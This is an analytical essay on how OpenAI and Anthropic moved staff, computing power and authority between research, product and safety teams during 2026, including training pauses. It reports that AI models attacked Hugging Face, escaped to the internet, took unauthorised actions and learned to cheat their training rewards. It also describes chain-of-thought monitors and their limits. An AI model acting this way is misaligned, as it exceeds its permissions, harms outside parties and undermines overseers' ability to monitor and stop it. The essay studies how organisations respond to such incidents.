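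In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness, the Italian news agency Adnkronos reported in *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. Candela had left that role most of a year earlier.

### The reorganisation of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving. Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and run safety systems since 2024. His exit followed Mark Chen's memo putting the safety teams under Mia Glaese. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems and would report to Glaese. Glaese was already a vice president of research, but she also headed alignment, the part of research closest to safety.

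Chen gave speed as the reason, writing that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly", which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever before. Testing had been under time pressure before. According to the Sun Journal, some safety staff felt pressed in spring 2024 to rush their tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May, and OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the model before the testing began. A year later the Financial Times reported that the company had cut testing from months to days. OpenAI told Obsolete that its practices were still "really rigorous". By February 2026 it had shipped more than 20 model updates within a year, by Tech Brew's count.

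Short cycles are a good reason to start safety work earlier, since a team that first sees a model when it is finished may have only days to examine it. Short cycles could also weaken the safety teams, because staff who share a manager with the people training the models may find it harder to ask for more time. In the passages that Zeff quotes, Chen takes the faster pace as given.

Wired reported the reorganisation before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July, so it was not a response to the attack. OpenAI already had some cause for concern, though. It had launched GPT-5.6 that same week and said that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

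OpenAI had also started moving safety towards research before July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts the July merger as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a post on a small website, relays a report by The Information that safety moved under Chen in spring 2026, while security went to Brockman. If that is right, the safety teams had lost their separate reporting line to Altman before the July merger, which then added a manager between them and Chen.

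### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. The company described the change as part of a "streamlining process" before its initial public offering, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business. Adnkronos reported that Scandinaro was staying at OpenAI and would focus on AI systems that can improve themselves.

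OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. It gave the same statement to the Indian news site ETV Bharat, which published it in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). TNW added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. At that point the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

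Both sides describe senior staff in charge of separate subjects, but it is unclear what Preparedness now consists of. OpenAI did not say whether anyone still belongs to it full time, or whether the subject leaders also have other duties. Its statement also did not name a head of Preparedness, although Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had one when it announced the July merger. Little may have changed in July. OpenAI had already described the work in 2025 as spread over several teams, so the Financial Times may have reported the end of a small coordinating group. A list of the people assigned to Preparedness in June and in September would answer most of these questions.

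The arrangement matters because some dangers span more than one specialty. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in the Hugging Face attack exploited security flaws and also acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. A cybersecurity specialist could recognise the first problem and an alignment researcher the second, but someone had to consider them together. Under the structure OpenAI describes, that person would be Jain. The company described her role as "interim" in July but called her "our head of safety" in August.

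### Changes on the product side

OpenAI's product and sales leaders were leaving at the same time. Fidji Simo, the head of AGI deployment and Altman's deputy, had begun medical leave in April. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported that OpenAI divided her responsibilities among other executives. She stepped down in July and stayed on as an adviser. Brockman, who had been running the product teams in her absence, kept them and also took charge of go-to-market strategy (how the company sells its products). CNBC described him as the new second-in-command and reported that OpenAI did not plan to replace Simo, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

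In August Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, announced that they were leaving too. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) called the departures an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. Brockman wanted a team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Anthropic was ahead in annual revenue, which had reached $47 billion by May, while ETV Bharat put OpenAI's at about $40 billion in August.

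Many people left both sides, so how OpenAI filled the vacant jobs is better evidence of which unit lost standing than the number of departures. Simo's duties went to a co-founder who was already president, and OpenAI immediately filled Dresser's post with Dali Rajic, the president of Wiz, a cybersecurity company. Heidecke's post went to an interim head, and the leadership of Preparedness appears to have passed to several specialists below her. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares and was behind a competitor, so this fits the evidence from the University of Illinois, where departments that brought in outside money had more power.

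The order to drop side quests also affected products, and OpenAI closed Sora, its app for generating video. But the order ranked work by its closeness to ChatGPT, and research on catastrophic risk does little to help sell subscriptions. A safety team could more easily escape such a cut if ChatGPT's next model could not launch without the team's approval.

### Earlier influence or a lost voice

Chen expected the merger to give safety staff earlier influence, while critics saw a loss of independence. The five signs of standing don't all support the same view.

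The reporting line supports the critics. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a newsletter post, notes that Glaese reports to Chen. A safety researcher who wants to take an objection to Altman now has to go through or around Chen, who is responsible for producing new models. But Glaese may have more influence with Chen than the head of a separate safety department would, and she can change research plans in her own teams without asking another unit. Security has a similar problem if it does report to Brockman, because he is also responsible for sales and would have to weigh its objections against them.

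OpenAI has lost experienced safety staff, though the merger may not be the cause. Axios lists Agarwal, Achiam, Heidecke and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, among the recent departures. Bakalar had been at OpenAI for less than a year, but the other three had spent about twenty years there between them. Gizmodo noted that Achiam had resigned four days before the news about Heidecke. New staff can run the same tests, but they may not know what the company promised in earlier years, or have enough authority to insist that it keep those promises. Superalignment's difficulties after Sutskever left suggest that losing such knowledge and authority can matter more than headcount.

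Computing power would be the clearest test, because in 2024 a vice president of research told the Superalignment team that the company had refused its requests for compute. Glaese, also a vice president of research, has been in charge of the safety teams since July 2026. If Chen is right, their share of compute should have grown after the merger, since she can argue for their experiments when research leaders allocate chips. The critics would expect her to cut those experiments first when a training run falls behind. Outsiders could tell which happened if OpenAI published the teams' share from before and after July.

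The merger is most likely to have helped by keeping safety staff better informed. Staff who work alongside the people training a model can learn about a risky plan before anyone carries it out, and they may find out more easily who is responsible for a safeguard. The attack on Hugging Face isn't good evidence against this, since it began only a day after Wired reported the merger. But splitting Preparedness by subject could leave staff less informed if specialists see only the results from their own area.

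Before the merger, the safety teams could only advise on releases, not stop them, and nothing in Wired's account of the merger changes that. Altman's views therefore matter a great deal. Tech Brew reports that he told the New Yorker he felt out of step with much of traditional AI-safety thinking, but that OpenAI would still run safety projects or "safety-adjacent" ones.

The loss of independence is better documented so far than any gain in influence, because outsiders know the reporting line but can't see the meetings where safety staff would gain influence. OpenAI could support Chen's account with a specific case, such as a training plan that researchers changed because a safety team objected early, or a launch that executives delayed on Glaese's advice.

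## What OpenAI's training pauses moved between research, product and safety

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models several times between July and September 2026, and also withheld a new model from release. The first pause came only a few weeks after the company's safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, inside research. The pauses were short and affected different people each time, so they are only a rough test of who gains and who loses when frontier research slows.

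### The stops of July and August

OpenAI's first pause came immediately after the attack on Hugging Face in July. The company suspended the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

Researchers lost labour as well as models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's AI agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. If agent and human output simply add up, agents produced more than three quarters of the total. The real loss was probably smaller, because the figure is OpenAI's own and researchers could presumably fall back on weaker models.

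On 7 August OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra because the model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company applied the same strict security requirements to all other hacking-related research. Eleven days later a significant number of these workloads were still on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Work that already met the new standard continued.

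On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer-facing products continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. Some press accounts merged this pause with the restrictions on Astra. Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development*, for example, described a two-week pause in the development of Astra itself. OpenAI describes two separate measures, and the restrictions on Astra lasted longer than two weeks for many workloads.

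The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while staff used smaller runs to check the safeguards and gather evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI let the large run go ahead on 28 August, ten days after publicly announcing the delay. Of the August measures, this one gave safety staff the most leverage, because the research unit had to wait for evidence that safety staff help produce.

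OpenAI has not said who ordered any of these pauses. Brockman gave a clue in a Bloomberg podcast in September, which Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026) summarises in Portuguese. He called allocating computing power the hardest problem at OpenAI and said he left as much of it as he could to others. He said "Mark or Jakob" decide where research computing goes, meaning Mark Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A training run needs computing power, so these two heads of research must at least have accepted the pauses, and they may have decided on them. Safety staff could have supplied the reasons without having the power to require a pause.

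### September's halt and the withheld model

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after restricting its own employees' use of the model. Later that month, after another model reached the internet, OpenAI imposed its broadest halt, which IT之家 reported lasted 11 days.

The September halt was harder on safety staff than the August pause because it also stopped evaluation of the most capable models. Engineers working on containment presumably had plenty of work.

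The cause of the September halt also raises doubts about the August repairs. OpenAI had said in August that it was designing its network controls so that no single compromised workload could open a path to the internet. It had only begun to put the new requirements in place, so the September escape may have happened in an environment that engineers had not yet rebuilt. If not, the new controls failed. Either way, the company had resumed training before its isolation was reliable.

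The halt was over by early October. Its length alone doesn't show what OpenAI had to fix before restarting, or whether all the work resumed at once. In July the company had restored workloads one at a time, which gives security staff a say in each restart. With a single restart date, they would have one large decision to influence, probably under more pressure. Together, the two-week pause and the 11-day halt took 25 days from work on OpenAI's newest models over about two months.

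OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, as Reuters reported in September. The product unit bore most of the loss. Chen had promised safety work that would change launch decisions when he merged safety into research, and this is the nearest public example. However, a test result is not the same as an objection from the safety team. Executives had the final say, and an executive who had just been through a public hacking scandal might have withheld the model without much persuasion.

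The product unit could still sell other models from the same generation. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page lists a safety document for GPT-6.1 Terra, dated 26 October, and links to an announcement of GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI treats the Sol line as less dangerous than Astra, since it set extra monitoring rules for Astra in August. A company gives up less by withholding its strongest version when it can sell weaker ones.

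### What happened to computing power

OpenAI was already moving resources within research before the pauses. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), citing ten current and former employees, reported in February that the company was favouring improvements to ChatGPT over experimental work. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits, and those who did not work on language models often received none, or too few to test their ideas. Chen rejected this account and said long-term, foundational research still took most of OpenAI's computing and investment.

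The August pauses therefore affected teams that had been doing well. Executives stopped training the latest language models, the work they had favoured in February. There is no sign that researchers on neglected projects got any of the idle chips.

Safety staff did get more computing power, at least by OpenAI's account. The company told reporters in August that it was increasing the computing power for research into how its systems reason and act, as Axios reported, but gave no amount. In September Chen reportedly told MIT Technology Review that 5% to 10% of computing had shifted from training new models to safety. The size of that shift depends on which total he meant. Suppose OpenAI has 100 units of computing power, spends 60 on research, and uses 30 of those 60 to train new models. The shift is then 5 to 10 units if Chen meant all computing, 3 to 6 if he meant research computing, and 1.5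 to 3 if he meant the computing used for training.

Chen may have counted monitoring as safety. If 20 of the 100 units go to running models under monitoring, the monitors need 4 units at OpenAI's estimated 20% overhead. Those 4 units could account for the whole shift under the two narrower readings, leaving safety researchers with no more chips for their own experiments than before.

Interpreted most broadly, the shift could be larger than the amount of computing promised to Superalignment. If OpenAI's total computing has grown fivefold since 2023, that promise would equal only 4% of the current total. The team did not get its chips despite that promise, and Chen and Pachocki can reverse the new shift at the next allocation. A safety team's position would be more secure if it controlled a fixed share of computing itself.

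### Borrowed engineers

The largest known group of reassigned staff moved to security. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that, according to Brockman, OpenAI paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" and redirected engineers to secure its systems with the help of AI models. The figure counts projects, so the share of engineers who moved could be higher or lower. Production engineers usually keep a company's live services running, so both product and research would have given up staff time.

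The engineers presumably go back to their old projects when a sprint ends. Glaese told Ruwitch that the company's response had been "an all-hands-on-deck effort", which also suggests a temporary arrangement. But OpenAI removed shared services that an attacker could exploit and cut back standing access rights, and those repairs will keep protecting the company after the borrowed staff have gone back.

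The sprint fits the prediction that power in a crisis may go to the engineers who can repair the problem. Security engineers could rebuild the research environments, and OpenAI gave them the people and authority to do so. But they may become easier to replace, because OpenAI expects AI models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If OpenAI is right, the importance security engineers had in the summer of 2026 may be brief, and the research unit may have another justification for its budget, since it trains the models that do the security work.

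### New powers to stop a run

OpenAI's 30-minute alarm procedure may remain in place after the borrowed staff return to their teams. A safety researcher with doubts about a run would normally have to convince colleagues that it was dangerous. Under the procedure, those who want the run to continue need conclusive evidence that the alarm is false, and if the teams can't agree in time, they should stop the run.

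The procedure gives the teams limited power. OpenAI calls it the "current implementation", so managers can presumably change it. The teams also depend on the monitoring system to raise the alarm. Part of that system examines a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. Forlini points to research, including work by Anthropic's scientists, which found that this text does not always match a model's motives or goals. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI knew of the risk and had designed its training to reduce it. Business Today reports that Brockman has since said chain-of-thought monitoring may work less well as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. If so, dangerous behaviour would trigger fewer alarms, and safety staff would have fewer chances to use their right to stop a run.

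On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, which it describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. It is probably the central control with the 35-second cut-off that IT之家 described. Control Room makes a decision to stop much easier to carry out than it was in July, when staff had to work out which workloads were risky and deal with them individually. A shared list of what is running should also help safety staff in quieter times, because they can only object to training runs they know about.

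However quickly Control Room can stop a run, its effect on safety staff's power depends on who may order the stop. If they can use it without a research leader's approval, they gain a power they lacked when they could only advise on large decisions, but if only Chen or Pachocki can authorise a stop, it makes the research unit's own control more efficient. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing which roles can stop a frontier run and which can restart one.

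### Product releases during the same months

The product unit kept releasing models and tools throughout this period, though it had troubles of its own.

| 2026 | Research and safety | Product |
|---|---|---|
| August | Restrictions on Astra and hacking research from 7 August; two-week pause in reinforcement learning; largest run on hold until 28 August | Work on existing products continues; chief revenue officer leaves |
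| September | 11-day halt to training and evaluation of the most capable models | Release of GPT-6 Astra from 3 September; freeze on new ChatGPT Pro subscriptions; shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October and November | Control Room (9 November) | GPT-6.1 Terra (safety document, 26 October); GPT-6 Cyber (5 November) |

The freeze on subscriptions is some evidence against the idea that the product unit gained by default while research waited. If it had, chips should have moved from training to customers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September the use of Astra had strained OpenAI's computing power so much that the company stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier. OpenAI was turning away some of its best-paying customers two weeks after letting its largest reinforcement learning run go ahead.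 It may have moved some chips to the product unit first and still run short, but a company that always put sales first would probably have delayed the training run again.

The product unit gained more clearly from the capability that had caused the alarm. In August OpenAI put its hacking research under its strictest safeguards, and in November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* links this commercial direction to Brockman. It also reports that in August he personally told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that she would be leaving OpenAI after eight months in the job. Her successor came from a cybersecurity company.

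Brockman has a serious argument for selling such a tool. He said in the September podcast that a model that finds weaknesses in software can help a criminal, but can also help the software's owner fix them first. He wants defenders to have the capability, with rigorous evaluations. He also expects many models to be able to break into a company's systems, perhaps within six months, so withholding OpenAI's model would not keep the capability from attackers for long. But the commercial interest changes the safety staff's position. In August, nobody had a sales target that depended on a model's hacking skill. A safety researcher who now finds GPT-6 Cyber too dangerous would be objecting to a product that the company's president favours.

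Each release also creates work for safety staff. OpenAI published nine posts in its safety newsroom between 7 October and 9 November, including updates on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, a report on community safety and a revised statement of how models should behave. Some may describe valuable protections. The posts are also the most visible part of the safety staff's output, and staff who spend October documenting product launches have less time to examine the next training run.

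Sales and user figures do not show whether the pauses helped or hurt the product unit. The $40 billion a year in sales that ETV Bharat reported in August is uncertain because fast-growing companies often calculate such a number by multiplying a recent month by twelve, and the result can differ greatly from what they earn over a year. That figure also predates the September halt and the loss of GPT-6.1 Astra, as does the Irish Times' February count of 800 million ChatGPT users. Later figures would mix the effect of the pauses with the effect of releasing Astra.

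### Why OpenAI paused, and what may last

OpenAI says it paused because its safeguards had to stay ahead of its models. In August it told reporters that the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the attack had made them more urgent. Altman defended the slower pace in September. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports his view that pacing means moving more slowly than the company could, but not stopping. He said no amount of competitive pressure could justify recklessness.

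Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists three explanations that cynics might give for the slowdown at leading AI companies: they want to keep competitors out, cut spending before they sell shares to the public, or hide a shortage of computing power. He also thinks the companies might be frightened by what they see in their newest models.

The evidence on these explanations is mixed. A shortage of computing power fits the freeze on ChatGPT Pro, but the freeze came after the August pause and OpenAI blamed it on demand for Astra. Saving money is hard to reconcile with what the company did during the pause. It says it rebuilt its research environments at "great cost", and it started its largest run on 28 August. The wish to keep competitors out is harder to dismiss. Pachocki called in September for voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety rules, and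 Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting Altman discussed a joint pause with rivals. Both a sincerely worried company and one hoping to keep its lead would want these measures. Altman also had to consider worried employees, since some had resigned and former researchers had issued public warnings.

Other critics thought OpenAI had stopped too little. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's obligations as a nonprofit, questions how quickly the company resumed training and evaluating the same models after only partial repairs. It has a strong example from before the pauses. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, blocked one route its agents had used to gain extra access, and resumed its hacking evaluations. The attack on Hugging Face began six days later. Security staff had the authority to make repairs in early July, but the company did not wait for a wider investigation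 of what its agents were doing. The August hold on the largest run improved on this, because OpenAI asked for evidence about the models' behaviour before going ahead.

The research unit lost several weeks and some freedom to run models as it liked, but it doesn't seem to have lost rank. Chen and Pachocki still allocate research computing, and the safety teams still report to Chen through Glaese. Pachocki and Glaese, who both have research roles, were the public faces of the pause. On 30 November Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and they also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

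Safety staff gained priority for scarce environments, more computing power and borrowed help. Executives can withdraw all of these once they feel confident again. The alarm procedure and Control Room are more durable, as is the requirement for a safety case before major reinforcement learning runs, if OpenAI keeps to it. Much depends on how the company rewrites its Preparedness Framework, a process that was under way in August. Altman argued that the older frameworks concentrated on finished models and that the industry now needed rules for development. Such rules could give safety staff a formal say in training for the first time. But OpenAI began the rewrite while the existing framework was forcing it to slow down, and the executives who accepted that delay will decide how much the new framework can slow them.

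## What Anthropic's slowdown moved, and the pause pledge it had dropped

OpenAI restricted its work on Astra under a framework that required it to slow down. Anthropic slowed parts of its research in the same months, but it had already dropped its own promise to pause.

### The pledge and version 3.0

Anthropic published its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023. The policy set the safeguards required at each level of model capability. Anthropic pledged that if a model was about to reach a level for which the company lacked adequate safeguards, it would pause development until it had them. In principle, safety staff could cite this rule when they wanted to stop work.

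Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies mainly on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models.

According to Futurism's summary, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company might not make the world safer. No law held its competitors to similar rules, so they would keep training and releasing stronger models while Anthropic waited, and Anthropic's safety research would fall out of date.

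This reasoning is most convincing for dangers that come from whichever company has the strongest model. If someone can build a weapon with a competitor's model, Anthropic gains little by withholding its own. The reasoning is less convincing for harm that starts inside Anthropic. If a Claude model escapes a test and breaks into someone else's network, a pause at Anthropic would have prevented the damage, whatever Google or OpenAI did.

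Critics reply that a conditional promise lets a company's competitors decide whether the company has to keep it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the industry, objects to a different Anthropic pledge, made in June, to slow down only if every rival did the same. The post argues that Anthropic would never have to keep that pledge because some rival would always refuse. Version 3.0 has a similar weakness. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a lead it considers large enough to allow a pause.

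Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doubts that this is much protection. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he had been wrong. The old policy was at least an attempt to settle in advance what evidence would count.

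Voluntary policies can be useful even when companies can change them, because legislators can more easily require a safeguard of every developer once several have adopted it. But that does little to help a safety researcher who needs to stop a training run before any such law exists.

### The summer pauses

In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had taken unauthorised actions. It stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own tests of them, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. For several weeks it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic described all this in a blog post.

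Anthropic chose what to pause based on what had gone wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. In a badly built environment, a model can learn to earn its reward by cheating, or by doing something harmful that the designers failed to rule out. Anthropic told Axios that it used the pauses to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which models run code.

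Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Pretraining researchers took on safeguard and security work too, though Axios doesn't say how many.

Not all of the 150 engineers joined the safety function. Reliability engineers keep a service running, which customers notice straight away, and privacy engineers protect people's data. Both are useful, but neither has much effect on whether a model escapes from a sandbox. The number of engineers who went to security is unknown.

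Each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria, which implies that its members would return to their old work afterwards. These criteria may have changed the product unit's position more than the loss of staff did. Feature work had to wait for proof of better security, so the product unit depended on whoever judged that proof. If the security team judged it, that team had, for a few weeks, the kind of control over another unit's work that Hickson and colleagues describe as a source of power. The product unit kept more of its independence if product managers assessed their own teams.

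As in OpenAI's later halt, some safety staff lost work too, because evaluators had fewer tests of unreleased models to run.

### From being watched to slowing down

In an August post, Anthropic said that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Amodei developed the idea in a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that many AI agents could cooperate in pursuing targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

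Amodei also thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act for long on their own or deceive people to any important degree, so researchers could learn little from them about how a dangerous system would behave. By 2026, researchers could study those problems in existing models. He thought that even one or two more years, if researchers spent them on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

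This changes part of the case for version 3.0. In February Anthropic had argued that safety research would go stale during a pause, but in September Amodei argued that researchers had more than enough to study in the models they already had. The two positions are compatible only if everyone slows down together, which Amodei proposed to achieve through coordination between companies in democratic countries and then between governments, including authoritarian ones. The only step he committed Anthropic to take alone was to admit embedded assessors.

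Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that letting others watch is different from slowing down. It compares Amodei with Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned, saying the industry was gambling with people's lives. It says the two men agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

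On 30 November Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun to slow down on its own. Its next model had been due to begin pretraining in November, but the company had put this off until January at the earliest, a delay of six weeks or more. It wanted the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and Anthropic would extend the delay if its safeguards were still inadequate in January.

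In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He presented the delay as a way to move slowly enough to steer. The people who had planned to start a large training run in November may have seen little difference between a delay and a pause.

Anthropic was also holding back the general release of some newer models because, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, safeguards were not yet strong enough to prevent misuse. The product unit therefore also had a setback in November, although that month's staff transfers mainly affected other teams.

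### Who moved, and for how long

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, gives the fullest account of the November transfers. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders.

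| Announced | Who moved | New work | Sign that the move would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August | About 150 product engineers | Security, reliability and privacy | Security exit criteria |
| 31 August | Pretraining researchers, number not given | Safeguards and security | Possibly the same exit criteria |
| 30 November | Dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | None reported |
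| 30 November, still under way | More than 100 others, including senior technical leaders | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | None reported |

Adding these numbers together would be a mistake. Mynavi News says the dozens of people had moved over the previous few months, so they may include the pretraining researchers from August. Some of the 150 product engineers had probably returned to their teams by November.

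Most of the August transfers came from the product unit and most of the November ones from research, but both rounds affected both units. Pretraining researchers were already doing security work in August. The inference team runs finished models for both customers and colleagues, so its losses in November affected the product unit too.

The order still fits what Anthropic needed at each point. In August it had to secure its systems quickly, and a product engineer can repair access controls without knowing how to train a model. By November it also wanted to improve its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data so that future models would behave better. Most of the people who knew how to do that were the researchers who had built those environments and datasets.

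The research unit's standing is therefore hard to judge from headcount alone. It lost staff and had to wait for its next large run. But an engineer who used to build training environments and now repairs them under the alignment label may be doing similar work with a different goal. This supports the prediction that researchers stay valuable during a slowdown because nobody else can change how a model behaves.

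The senior leaders could help the safety function most. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them as former leaders of capabilities work, the research that makes models stronger. OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get computing power after it lost Ilya Sutskever, and leaders so experienced in winning resources could prevent a similar problem at Anthropic. They could also end up directing the safety work, with the existing safety staff reporting to them. The safety function would then have more people and chips, but former capabilities leaders would decide how to use them. Organisation charts from before and after the transfers would help show which happened, but Anthropic hasn't published any.

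Another change could affect the research unit for longer. Mathur reports that Anthropic now assesses important advances in its algorithms before using them in training, checking both their safety and how easily staff can monitor the resulting model. A new training method might make a model more capable but its reasoning harder to follow. If safety staff can reject such a method, they have a say in research well before the model is finished, but the assessment may be closer to a routine design review if the inventors' own managers carry it out.

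It is uncertain how permanent these changes are. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and he calls them steps that "we hope to formalize over time". Product engineers in August had exit criteria, but nobody has reported a return date for the researchers who moved in November. They may stay for years or go back in January to work on the training run. A January return is a real possibility because the transfers took people from the teams that would normally carry out the run.

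Mathur's list of Amodei's names for the new work does not include compliance. In September Amodei wrote about the difficulty of "verifying compliance" in agreements with authoritarian governments, and in November he argued that "simply complying" with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. He seems to regard compliance as a minimum that may fall well short of reasonable care.

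Some of the reassigned staff may still spend their days on documents, because monitoring and safeguards need records and Anthropic has Risk Reports to write. Mowshowitz says the company wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law, and he takes this as evidence that it will prepare one submission for the law and another "for real". OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. Separate documents could protect engineers from legal paperwork, or they could give regulators a version that has little effect on daily decisions.

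### Fourteen days without the newest model

Anthropic has also begun to limit how it uses its own models. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. They may use it for alignment, security and safety work once the company has confirmed that the model is safe to run internally.

The purpose is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build the next ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

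For those two weeks, safety researchers can use the company's best model while capabilities researchers have to use an older one, which changes the usual order of access. This advantage could last longer than the early access OpenAI gave its safety staff in August, because it recurs whenever a new model advances the frontier.

How much this hinders capabilities research depends on how often that happens. Anthropic released new Claude models on 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart. If it finished a frontier model every 48 days, capabilities researchers would be without the newest one for almost 30% of the time. They would still have its predecessor, so they would lose only the difference between the two. Amodei's proposed law would be much more restrictive than his company's experiment. With a wait of 60 to 90 days and the same pace of training, a newer model would arrive before the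 wait for the last one had ended, so researchers would always be building with a model at least one generation old.

Tech Trenches doubts that the 14 days restrict anyone. Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work, and the blog found no commitment to log what the new model does or to publish the log. The line between safety work and other research will often be unclear. A researcher who uses the new model to find faults in a training environment is improving alignment, but the next model may also learn faster in the repaired environment. An honest team could classify that project either way, and its manager would have a reason to call it safety work.

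Still, safety staff can invoke the rule if a colleague uses the model for capabilities research on the tenth day. The outcome would depend on who hears the objection, which Anthropic has not made clear.

### What the slowdown cost

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are closely matched and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Google kept releasing models during the delay. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and 18 November, when Gemini 4 Neon came out. Google says Neon ranks first on a coding-agent index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

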